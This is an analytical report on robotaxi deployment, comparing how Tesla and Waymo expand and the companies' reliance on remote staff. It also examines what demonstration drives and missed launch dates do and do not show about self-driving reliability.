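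Once Tesla removes human supervisors from its cars, it expands much as Waymo does, starting in a bounded area and then enlarging it. Tesla has expanded faster, however. Its first-day area in San Antonio was more than eleven times the size of its first-day area in Houston less than seven months earlier. Better software, a greater willingness to take risks, or a more generous way of drawing maps could explain the increase.

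The routes also expose a company to different problems at different times. Waymo learns early, while its fleet is small, how its system behaves with nobody to correct it, but it encounters each new kind of road late. Its trouble on freeways came after more than 200 million driverless miles, most of them probably on city streets. Tesla encounters a wide variety of roads early, with a driver at the wheel to limit the damage. It learns late how the system copes alone, and if it removes monitors quickly, it may learn this in many cities at once.

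### Is supervised driving a "false summit"?

In August 2026 Waymo described the idea of reaching full autonomy by simply improving a Level 2 system as a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain from below, although the real top is further on. Waymo did not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reasonably took Tesla to be the target.

Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because people who supervise a car may resolve awkward situations without noticing. A driver who sees a confused cyclist ahead might touch the brake long before the system has to decide anything, so its developers never find out what it would have done. Simulation can hide problems in the same way. Waymo concludes that only a "purpose-built" system, tested first on closed courses and then on the road without a human, can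 reach maturity safely.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a related argument in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He argued that even the largest AI models still produce confident errors, and a passenger in a moving car cannot just ask the model again. In a Level 2 car the driver can correct such an error, so a developer can release a system that makes them fairly often. Axios points out that if there is no shortcut, Waymo's long head start is worth a great deal of money.

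A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates the smoothing problem. Some driverless taxis stopped, but Tesla told the Public Utilities Commission that all its rides that day had finished without interruption. It credited its training, since the software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. But each of those cars had a driver who could override the software at any time, and Tesla did not say how often the drivers did so. The completed rides therefore don't show whether the software handled every junction or drivers had to intervene at several of them.

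Tesla's first argument for its approach is the amount of data it can collect. FSD is in more than two million cars, and if each drove only ten miles a day with it, the fleet would cover Waymo's driverless total to June 2026 in two weeks. At that rate, Tesla's fleet would encounter a once-in-ten-million-miles event twice a day, while Waymo would have encountered about 27 in all its driverless driving. The second argument is cost, since customers have already paid for the cars that collect the data, and cameras are cheap. Third, Tesla argues that a system trained on so many different roads will generalise to new ones, and cites its early results in China.

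The argument from data is strong for finding rare situations but much weaker for showing what the system would do in them. If the customer takes over, the recording shows how a person handled the situation. Replaying the scene in simulation only partly shows what the system would have done. The argument from generality has a similar gap, because a driverless service must make very few serious mistakes as well as work in a wide range of conditions.

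Waymo has good grounds for saying that supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones, but much less evidence for its stronger claim that a system which began as driver assistance cannot mature safely. Tesla now gathers driverless miles too, so its system is no longer learning only under supervision. Waymo puts specialists back behind the wheel for freeway testing. It offers no comparison between a purpose-built system and a converted one, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. If Tesla's driverless taxis crash as rarely as Waymo's under similar conditions, Tesla will have shown that a driver-assistance system can develop into a safe driverless one.

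### Zoox, Apollo Go, Aurora and Mobileye

Most other taxi programmes are closer to Waymo's approach, partly because they have no private customers to supervise their cars. Zoox designed its vehicle as a taxi, so it has never had a Level 2 product to upgrade. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a register of plans for emergency crews, lists one Zoox plan for its robotaxi and another for its test fleet, so the company evidently still tests with other vehicles. Baidu's Apollo Go also runs driverless taxis in chosen cities.

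Aurora, which has also filed a plan in Texas, has to define its ODD differently because it hauls freight. A long-distance truck needs motorways from the first day and can avoid most city streets, roughly the reverse of what Waymo's taxis do now. Aurora can also expand one route at a time.

Mobileye comes closest to Tesla's order, since it supplied carmakers for years before planning its own ride-hailing service. But Tesla makes and sells both the car and its software, so it can change them together. A supplier has to agree such changes with the carmaker, at least until it runs its own fleet.

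### The same Tesla software at Level 2 and Level 4

Tesla uses closely related software in customers' cars and in its taxis. Fortune (2025) described the first taxis as slightly modified versions of the Model Y that Tesla sells to the public, and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) attributes the taxi service to its "Full Self-Driving technology". In California, Tesla's ride service uses the customers' product, FSD (Supervised), with a driver at the wheel. Tesla offers both kinds of ride through one app. In July 2025 it told users that Californian trips had a safety driver and that trips elsewhere were "conducted autonomously", according to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). The Austin trips described this way still had a human monitor in the car.

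| | Customer's car | Tesla ride in California | Tesla taxi in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level Tesla declares | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Person at the wheel | Owner or another driver | Safety driver | Usually nobody, since about September 2026 |
| Who catches a failure | The driver | The safety driver | The system, with remote support |
| Where it drives | Most roads | Tesla's service area | Tesla's service area, without highways in September 2026 |
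| State permission | Ordinary rules for drivers | Permit for a chauffeured car service | Authorization as a driverless service, since May 2026 |

Removing the driver changes the risk even if the software stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. The car then crashes once in a million miles. Without the driver, it crashes once in 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often. A system can therefore have a good safety record at Level 2 and still be too dangerous to run without a driver. To keep the same crash rate in this example, Tesla would have to make the software's dangerous mistakes a hundred times rarer, restrict it to easier driving, or combine the two.

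The taxi must also handle failures without a driver. If it loses its connection or a part fails, it flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* welcomes this, because current Level 2 systems tend to slow down and stop in a traffic lane when they fail and nobody takes over. After a crash or a police stop, the taxi stays out of autonomous mode until a Tesla employee has reviewed the incident and switched it back on, whereas the driver of a private car can take the wheel and continue.

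A Cybercab passenger cannot take over the driving because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The passenger can touch "Pull Over" on the screen or press an emergency stop button, and the car will look for a safe place at the side of the road. If that fails and there is immediate danger, pulling the door lever all the way up makes the car stop in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. All of these controls rely on the driving system, so none helps much if that system is not working properly.

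Tesla also has more control over a taxi than over a customer's car. It chooses the area, can keep the vehicle indoors before a storm, and sends it to be cleaned, which matters because the car depends on its cameras. These advantages may let slightly weaker software run safely without a driver. A successful taxi service therefore does not show that a private Tesla could safely drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go.

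### What proof comes before the human leaves?

Waymo says it conducts a formal safety review before each deployment, combining several kinds of measurement with expert judgment. It publishes the criteria. High-definition maps help it start checking a new area sooner and offer driverless rides from the first public trip. The review process evidently has gaps, because Waymo used it to approve freeway driving by cars that later entered construction zones, and approved freeway driving again in July.

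Tesla has removed its monitors gradually, starting with a handful of cars in Austin. This limits the harm if removing them is a mistake, and Tesla can learn from each stage before starting the next. But outsiders cannot tell what result Tesla required at each stage, and James notes that it has not published detailed safety or disengagement data for these operations. Before the Cybercab went into service, Roy reported for Reuters that the law professor Bryant Walker Smith saw no public information suggesting that Tesla was close to safely deploying a vehicle without conventional controls. Tesla has since deployed one, but Smith's complaint about the lack of public information still applies.

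State law affects the timing as well. Since 28 May 2026 a commercial driverless service in Texas has needed state authorization, and Tesla certified its own system as Level 4 to qualify, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. In January 2026 Tesla told California that it lacked the permits for a driverless ride service. A Tesla taxi therefore has a human in San Francisco and usually none in Dallas, but this difference is not by itself evidence of how well it drives in either city.

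### Who pays, and who is liable?

Waymo pays for its own fleet, including the sensors and the plant in Arizona where it fits them to vehicles. It has to recover those costs from fares, even though its cars often drive empty. Tesla's customers buy the car and the software, and supply driving data as they use them. This makes early expansion very cheap for Tesla, though the saving depends on the hardware being good enough. Tesla's older cars will need new computers and cameras before they can drive unsupervised, so Tesla has only postponed some of the cost.

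As its taxi service grows, Tesla takes on more of the kinds of costs that Waymo has. It has to build Cybercabs, charge and clean them, and staff a support line. One possible obstacle is a federal cap of 2,500 vehicles a year on exemptions for designs that do not meet safety standards. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the cap would not apply to the Cybercab.

Liability differs even more sharply between the two uses of Tesla's software. Tesla's terms for Australian customers make the owner responsible for safe operation, and for speeding and other violations, even while FSD is driving. Under its American subscription terms, disputes go to an arbitrator rather than a judge or jury, and Tesla will reimburse a subscriber no more than one monthly payment. These terms leave the customer with much of the risk, although a pedestrian, who hasn't agreed to them, can still sue Tesla.

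A driverless taxi has no customer at the wheel to take that risk. A company that runs its own taxis should expect to face the claims when they crash, and it could also lose its permits. It therefore has a financial reason to demand far better driving before it removes the human driver than before it sells a Level 2 system to motorists, even if it cares equally about safety in both cases.

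## How much do driverless cars depend on remote staff?

Companies that run taxis without a human driver keep remote staff on duty to help cars that get stuck. The fullest account of their work comes from an inquiry by Edward J. Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora and three smaller American developers, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. All seven described how their remote staff work but declined to say how often their vehicles need help.

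### What happens when a car requests help

Vehicles usually send a request to remote staff when their software cannot interpret a scene with confidence. An unusual road closure may prompt a request from one of Aurora's trucks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional gives the example of odd traffic controls in a place where passengers get in and out. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed without an answer, and some requests simply check whether the cabin is clean.

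Software then assigns the request to someone who is free. Waymo's system picks someone certified for that type of request. Tesla's operators watch a queue and cannot connect to a car whenever they like. At Zoox, the remote worker sees and hears what the car's sensors pick up and can also see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff get feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but no pictures or sound from the cabin.

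Remote staff often just approve a plan the car has already worked out. They can also suggest a different path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment. In a video that Waymo cites in its reply to Markey, a car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

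The driving system stays in charge while it waits for remote staff to reply. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly by then. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. When remote advice isn't enough, Motional can send someone to the car.

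### Advice and direct control

All of this is remote assistance, because the person only advises. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may also drive. Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The car must be stationary when the operator takes over, and the software limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla's staff can also order a "nudge", a short, slow movement forwards or backwards.

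Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained employees remotely move a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. The car creeps out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026 Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Delay matters much more when the remote person is driving. Motional's pictures take about 300 milliseconds to reach its staff, and a message takes about 80 to get back. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but if someone drove a car over that connection at 30 mph, it would travel about five metres before it could respond to an event, even if the driver reacted instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel 1.7 metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

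Remote advice usually stays correct for longer than remote driving commands. A closed lane will still be closed half a second later, and the car checks for new obstacles before it moves. Losing the connection is also less serious when staff only give advice, because the automated system is already driving and can continue to a safe stopping place. If a remotely driven car loses its connection, the automated system has to take over and stop safely, possibly in a situation it had already failed to handle. Tesla's software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands, which reduces this risk but can't rule out a later failure.

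Markey's office also treats differences in delay as a safety problem for remote assistance, but this is less convincing. A person needs seconds to look at a scene and answer, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. A car that needed human advice to avoid an imminent collision would crash with either delay.

Wrong answers from remote staff are a more serious problem. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A car can probably reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer about a scene it could not interpret itself.

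### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. In July 2025 a safety monitor requested support when a car would not move forward. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator took over after a monitor asked for help with navigation, and drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with no passengers aboard (O'Kane, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, 2026).

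The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A car had stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to drive it out. Tesla calls this person a "remote assistance operator" in the crash record, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, but under SAE's definitions the job was remote driving.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, brings the total to five and stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But companies file these reports only after crashes, so takeovers without a crash don't appear in them. Without the total number of takeovers, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky they are. The reports do establish that Tesla's staff have driven cars remotely on public roads, and that the speed limit didn't stop them from hitting stationary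 objects. A poor view or a misjudgment could explain these collisions as easily as delay.

The way Tesla coded the five crashes can mislead anyone who uses the data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, found that Tesla had listed the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written description shows who was driving. Tesla kept all such descriptions secret until May 2026.

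Motorhead also found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. This fits the two companies' statements that they do not use remote driving. The reports are weaker evidence about bad advice from remote staff, because a report might not mention that someone had advised the car before the crash. When Markey asked about such cases, Motional answered that it had had none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

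### What the companies disclosed, and what they withheld

| Company | Remote centres | Staff on duty | One-way delay | May staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | About 70 | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | More than one, all in the US | Not given | 333 ms at worst | No |
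| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given | Not given | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | "Relatively small number" | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | US | Not given | 200 ms | No |

These are the companies' own figures from early 2026. Markey did not write to any Chinese operator, so his inquiry produced no staffing, training or delay figures for Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide. Waymo told him that some American and Chinese companies use remote driving, but Waymo competes with them and gave no numbers.

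About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. Senator Markey's office objects that holding a foreign licence does not replace passing an American test. The objection has some force because a remote worker's mistake contributed to the school bus violation, but its report does not establish where that worker was or what licence they held. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex emergencies for a team based in the United States.

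Training and working hours vary between companies. Motional's course takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed track. Waymo retrains its staff every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including whether staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them. Tesla gives its operators classroom and behind-the-wheel training, and requires them to have held an American licence for at least three years. Zoox says its training follows California's rules and SAE's recommendations, but doesn't say how long it takes. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

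Markey asked how often staff helped and how often their input changed what the vehicle planned to do. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since its cars resolve most of them on their own, and that the data would help competitors. The first objection is fair for the total number of requests, but not for Markey's second question, which would count only the requests where staff input changed the vehicle's plan.

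Waymo says it has "materially reduced" requests for remote help per mile, but gives no figure. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This is good evidence that its software has got better at getting round such obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, because the total number of interactions could have risen while that share fell.

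### How many cars can one person support?

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but it has published both numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per person, but many of those vehicles are parked or charging. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If a working taxi averages 15 mph including stops (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), about 1,600 vehicles are on the road at once, or about 23 for each remote worker on duty.

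The number of people busy at any moment is

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If each of the 1,600 cars needed a person's help five times an hour, for half a minute each time, the fleet would keep about 67 people busy (1,600 × 5 × 0.5 ÷ 60). It would keep the same number busy if each car needed help only once every two hours, but for five minutes. The same staff could therefore serve a fleet whose cars need help every three miles or one whose cars need it every 30.

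The cars might also need help far less often. If each made one five-minute request every 20 hours, fewer than seven people would be busy and the rest would be on standby. Waymo must keep some people free because requests do not arrive evenly, and a power cut can make many cars request help at once. Some staff also deal with collisions and towing. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can add people or reduce the number of taxis available.

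A company can also improve its ratio of cars to remote staff without improving its software. It can keep the cars on easier streets, let them wait longer for an answer, or send a local crew to collect them. A company that programs its cars to request help at slight uncertainty may need many staff even if the software rarely makes mistakes.

The same calculation isn't possible for Tesla because it has not said how many remote operators support its robotaxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of alleged speeding in school zones, estimated that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis in October.

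### Is a car with remote help self-driving?

Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, even if the helpers never touch the controls. The school bus case supports this, since a remote worker can influence whether a car breaks a safety law. Driverless mileage includes miles in which a person told the car how to get past an obstacle, so it doesn't show how often the cars need help. As long as the companies keep secret how often people help, the public has to trust them about how much their cars do alone.

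Miller (2026), however, argues in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* that the remote help Waymo described to the Senate should be treated as normal, not as a shameful admission. Human drivers get help too. Aurora compares its remote staff to dispatchers, who advise truckers about road closures but are not considered to be driving the trucks. SAE's levels support this view, since a remote adviser performs neither the driving task nor the fallback.

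Waymo's staffing figures strengthen the defence. If 1,600 cars are moving and 70 people are on duty, those people could drive or watch for at most about 4% of the driving time, even if each handled one car at a time and never took a break. Waymo's remote staff therefore cannot be driving the fleet, though they may still resolve many of the hardest situations.

Tesla's position is less clear because it uses remote driving and has not published its staff numbers. The five crashes do not rule out Level 4. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control, so it may already have performed the fallback that Level 4 requires. In its description of the fifth, Tesla does not say why the car needed an operator.

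A Level 4 system has to be able to stop safely without help. Cars that pull over when they lose contact with remote staff are meeting that requirement, though Markey's office sees this as another sign of dependence. Such a car can protect its passengers on its own but may still need remote help to finish the trip. A company could therefore have very safe cars and still need a large remote workforce to keep them from blocking streets.

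Senator Edward Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote operations. His office said he was also preparing a bill that would impose reporting requirements and set standards for where remote staff work, how they qualify and how much delay is acceptable (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If companies had to report how often an answer from remote staff changes a vehicle's plan, regulators could begin to compare how much help each company's cars need on similar roads.

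## What do demonstrations and announced launch dates show?

Developers keep many of their operating figures secret but readily publish videos of good drives and dates for the next launch. People often infer too much from the drives, which are evidence about capability, and from the launch dates, which are predictions about readiness.

### What one successful drive proves

One successful drive is enough to prove that a system can do something people doubted was possible. But it shows very little about how often the system fails, which is what a passenger needs to know.

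Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 miles on average, at random. It gets through any given mile with probability 0.999, so its chance of completing a 20-mile drive without a mistake is

0.999^20 ≈ 0.98

or about 98 in 100. A system with one mistake in a million miles would complete the same drive 99,998 times in 100,000. Someone who watches one clean drive can't tell the two apart. Over four million miles, roughly a week's driving for Waymo's fleet in early 2026, the first system would make 4,000 serious mistakes and the second would make four.

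Even this calculation holds only if the drive is a fair sample. A developer can choose an easy route, hour and weather, map the route in advance and practise on it. It can also try as many times as it likes and release only the best recording. Viewers may not see all the support the car has. When Tesla first ran taxis in Austin without a safety monitor, other cars followed them, which a video of the empty driver's seat would not have shown. According to Teslarati, Musk told investors in late January 2026 that Tesla had stopped using these "chase cars" the day before.

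Repeated attempts alone can make a poor system look good. If a system averages m miles between mistakes, its chance of driving d miles without one is about e^(−d/m). A system that averages 20 miles between mistakes therefore completes a 20-mile route without a mistake about 37 times in 100. In five attempts, it has about a 90% chance of at least one run without a mistake.

### Four demonstrations

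In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set off from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan that steered itself using a video camera. Jochem's account of the trip appears in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015). The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, on a route planned mainly along interstate highways. The team had built the vehicle and software in about four months for under $20,000.

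The computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*, so the van would be classed as Level 1 today. The researchers also had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and sometimes because of shadows or a low sun.

The trip supported the team's case that automated steering on highways was practical, and it produced data for improving the software. It did not test city driving. Despite the 98% figure, the researchers expected at the time that full autonomy would take another 10 to 20 years, as Pomerleau recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

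In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip from San Francisco to New York. That is almost the same percentage as twenty years earlier, although the newer car did far more than steer. The percentage can also rise without any improvement in the software. The Drive describes an old Prius that crossed the country 99% autonomously with a $1,000 add-on device. Its driver had found that every stop for fuel or a change of driver added two or three minutes of hands-on time, so he fitted an extra 32-gallon fuel tank.

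Tesla's video of October 2016 had a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports how Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described the making of the video when he testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy agreed that the video did not show what customers' cars could do at the time, and said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

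Tesla's test report to California suggests how many attempts it may have needed. In 2016 the company recorded 182 disengagements (switching off automated driving because of a failure or a safety concern) in 550 miles. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, notes that nearly all of them occurred over one long weekend in October, possibly during filming. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog makes the stronger claim that Tesla drove 96% of the miles in three rainy days, mainly to film advertising.

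That is about one disengagement every three miles. If disengagements came at random, and assuming a ten-mile run, about one run in 27 would have none. Tesla drove far enough that weekend for about 50 such runs, so it could have expected one or two without a disengagement. The video therefore supported only the claim that an experimental car could follow a mapped route at least once. The testimony contradicts the caption, because drivers had to take over during the preparations.

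In the third demonstration, on 27 June 2025, a new Model Y with nobody in it drove from Tesla's Austin factory to its buyer in about 30 minutes (Fortune, 2025). The car used highways and reached 72 mph, and Musk said no remote operator controlled it, according to Transport Topics' *Musk Says First Tesla Drove Itself From Factory to Customer*. This is better evidence than the 2016 video because nobody was aboard to correct a mistake, and Tesla evidently trusted the software enough to risk a crash in public.

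The delivery was still one short trip, and the video doesn't show how often Tesla had rehearsed it. B2B News' *Tesla completes first fully driverless car delivery* (2025) reports that Tesla had not disclosed which software or hardware the car used. The car finished at a red-painted kerb, which in American cities usually means no stopping.

Tesla had not repeated the delivery by April 2026, according to AGI Friday's sceptical blog post *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*. In September 2026, more than a year after an empty Tesla had driven on highways in Austin, the company's taxis there still could not use highways. Tesla had shown that its car could drive on a highway, but presumably did not yet think it reliable enough to carry passengers on one every day.

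Recent long drives are better evidence because they cover far more miles. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 David Moss, a Tesla owner, travelled 2,732.4 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach in South Carolina without taking over from FSD. The trip was part of a run of more than 11,000 consecutive miles without manual input between 25 November and 31 December, which Business Insider confirmed from Moss's vehicle data and travel logs, according to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Driver Logs 11,000 Miles Without Touching the Wheel*. By July 2026 Moss was reporting 20,000 miles.

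A car that often needed help would be extremely unlikely to drive 11,000 miles without a takeover. If it needed one takeover per 1,000 miles on average, it would succeed about once in 60,000 attempts. But Moss became known because he succeeded, and many other Tesla customers could try the same thing. If the average were one takeover per 2,000 miles and 1,000 owners attempted the drive, about four would succeed, and the news would report those four.

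Moss also avoided border checkpoints and other places where he would have had to take over, even when this added miles, according to DIY Wrap Club. At one stop his hosts brought a charger to the car because they "didn't want to risk any non-FSD mileage", according to a comment on AGI Friday. A driver protecting a record may also wait a little longer before touching the brake. All this makes the run less typical of ordinary use, though none of it is cheating.

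Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents the trip as proof of the system's reliability. The trip supports the claim that FSD can sometimes go thousands of miles between takeovers on American roads. It doesn't establish the average distance between takeovers, and Moss had to be ready to take over throughout.

### Announced dates and what happened

In October 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, one of the first target dates Tesla missed. Another team of enthusiasts completed that route without intervention in early 2026, a few weeks after Moss's trip, but they too were supervising a Level 2 system.

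Musk's later forecasts have mostly been about robotaxis. In July 2025 he expected Tesla's service to reach half the US population by the end of the year, but a year later it had reached only a handful of cities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). In October 2025 he expected to remove the safety monitors by year-end and was working to expand to eight to ten more areas, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*.

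Tesla's targets for 2026 were just as ambitious. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* reports a plan for seven more cities in the first half of the year. PYMNTS's *Tesla Bets Future Growth on Optimus Robots and Autonomous Vehicles* reports a December target of dozens of major cities, and perhaps a quarter to half of the country, if regulators approved.

The table compares these dates with some set by Waymo, by Ford, and by General Motors for its self-driving company, Cruise.

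| Company | Claim | Date made | Date promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Taxi without steering wheel or pedals | August 2016 | 2021 | Never launched; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Tesla | Car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Missed; supervised drive in early 2026 |
| Cruise | Driverless taxis in large cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Missed; paid driverless rides from 2022, closed by General Motors in December 2024 |
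| Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its taxi service | March 2018 | First two years of production | Missed; about 2,000 cars in the whole commercial fleet in August 2025 |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis for the public in Phoenix | May 2018 | End of 2018 | Paid service on time, but with staff at the wheel; driverless for the public in October 2020 |
| Waymo | Rides for the public in Miami | December 2024 | 2026 | Kept, January 2026 |
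| Tesla | Paid taxis in Austin | January 2025 | June 2025 | Kept, with monitors and invited riders |
| Tesla | Taxis for half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed; two areas, with staff in the cars |
| Tesla | Taxis without safety monitors | October 2025 | End of 2025 | First rides in January 2026 |
| Tesla | Seven more cities | January 2026 | June 2026 | Seventh opened in November 2026 |
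| Tesla | Dozens of major US cities | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Eight cities in early November |
| Waymo | 8,000 cars | By October 2026 | End of 2026 | About 4,000 in October |
| Tesla | Cybercabs in Dallas | October 2026 | November 2026 | In service by early December |

These are well-known promises rather than a random sample, so the share that failed doesn't show how often developers miss their dates in general. Still, the companies were best at keeping promises to launch in one named city within about a year. Fortune (2025) called Tesla's date for Austin "far ahead of industry projections", and Tesla kept it. The driverless delivery that followed came a day earlier than Musk had announced. Tesla had also said it would not start building the Cybercab until 2026, and the vehicle began carrying passengers in September of that year.

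A company can often meet a launch date by changing its deployment assumptions. Waymo met its date in Phoenix by keeping employees at the wheel, and Tesla met its date in Austin by using monitors and limiting rides to a select group. Tesla launched on time, but its software was not ready to drive without a monitor. A rider's video from the first day, described by Fortune (2025), shows a taxi beginning a left turn, swerving back and ending up on the wrong side of a double yellow line.

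### Why the forecasts fail

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, which may be enough for a demonstration, and one that works 99% of the time has its second. Each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth and, in Karpathy's experience, takes about the same amount of work.

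Suppose a system makes a serious mistake every ten miles and needs to reach one every ten million miles, which means cutting its mistake rate tenfold six times. If each tenfold cut takes two years, then after four years the system makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. Its developers have removed 99% of the mistakes, and it completes 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without one, but they still have eight years of work left. Anyone who judges readiness by the demonstrations, or by the share of mistakes removed, will announce a launch date that is far too early.

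Karpathy himself once took a good demonstration as a sign that self-driving technology was very close to ready. In about 2014 Waymo, then still Google's self-driving project, gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto, but the public had to wait about six years for driverless rides. He roughly estimates that Tesla's system gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, each nine being a tenfold cut in the failure rate.

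The march of nines is a rule of thumb, not a measured law. A better training method might remove many kinds of mistake at once, so that a step takes less work. But rarer mistakes take longer to find. To see ten examples of a mistake, developers need about 10,000 miles of driving if it happens once in 1,000 miles, and about ten million if it happens once in a million.

Companies also blame regulation. In July 2026 Tesla's Lars Moravy told analysts, "Regulatory situations are different city by city". This explanation is fair in California but weaker in Texas, because most of Tesla's cars in Austin still had monitors in April, before the state required any authorization. Tesla's caution about the software probably mattered more there.

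Companies have another reason to announce optimistic dates, because investors can reward them long before anyone knows whether they will meet those dates. Tesla's shares rose in after-hours trading when it presented its plans in January 2026, and Morningstar raised its estimate of their value. In July, after Musk and his colleagues sounded more cautious about the taxi rollout, the shares fell by almost 10% in a day. Other parts of Tesla's results may have contributed to both movements.

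### What a missed date implies

Musk's record is a good reason to expect that he will meet his next large target late or on a smaller scale, but it is weak evidence about how well Tesla's cars drive now. Waymo was almost two years late in offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, and it later accumulated the largest published driverless mileage. Tesla also missed its dates, but by January 2026 it had run a taxi without a human supervisor aboard.

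A programme can also speed up soon after many investors have judged it slow. In July 2026 Barclays analysts wrote that many investors saw Tesla's expansion as "somewhat 'slow'". Tesla's cars had by then driven 380,000 miles without a monitor. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, the total was nearly two million by the end of September, about twice the figure Tesla had announced at the start of that month.

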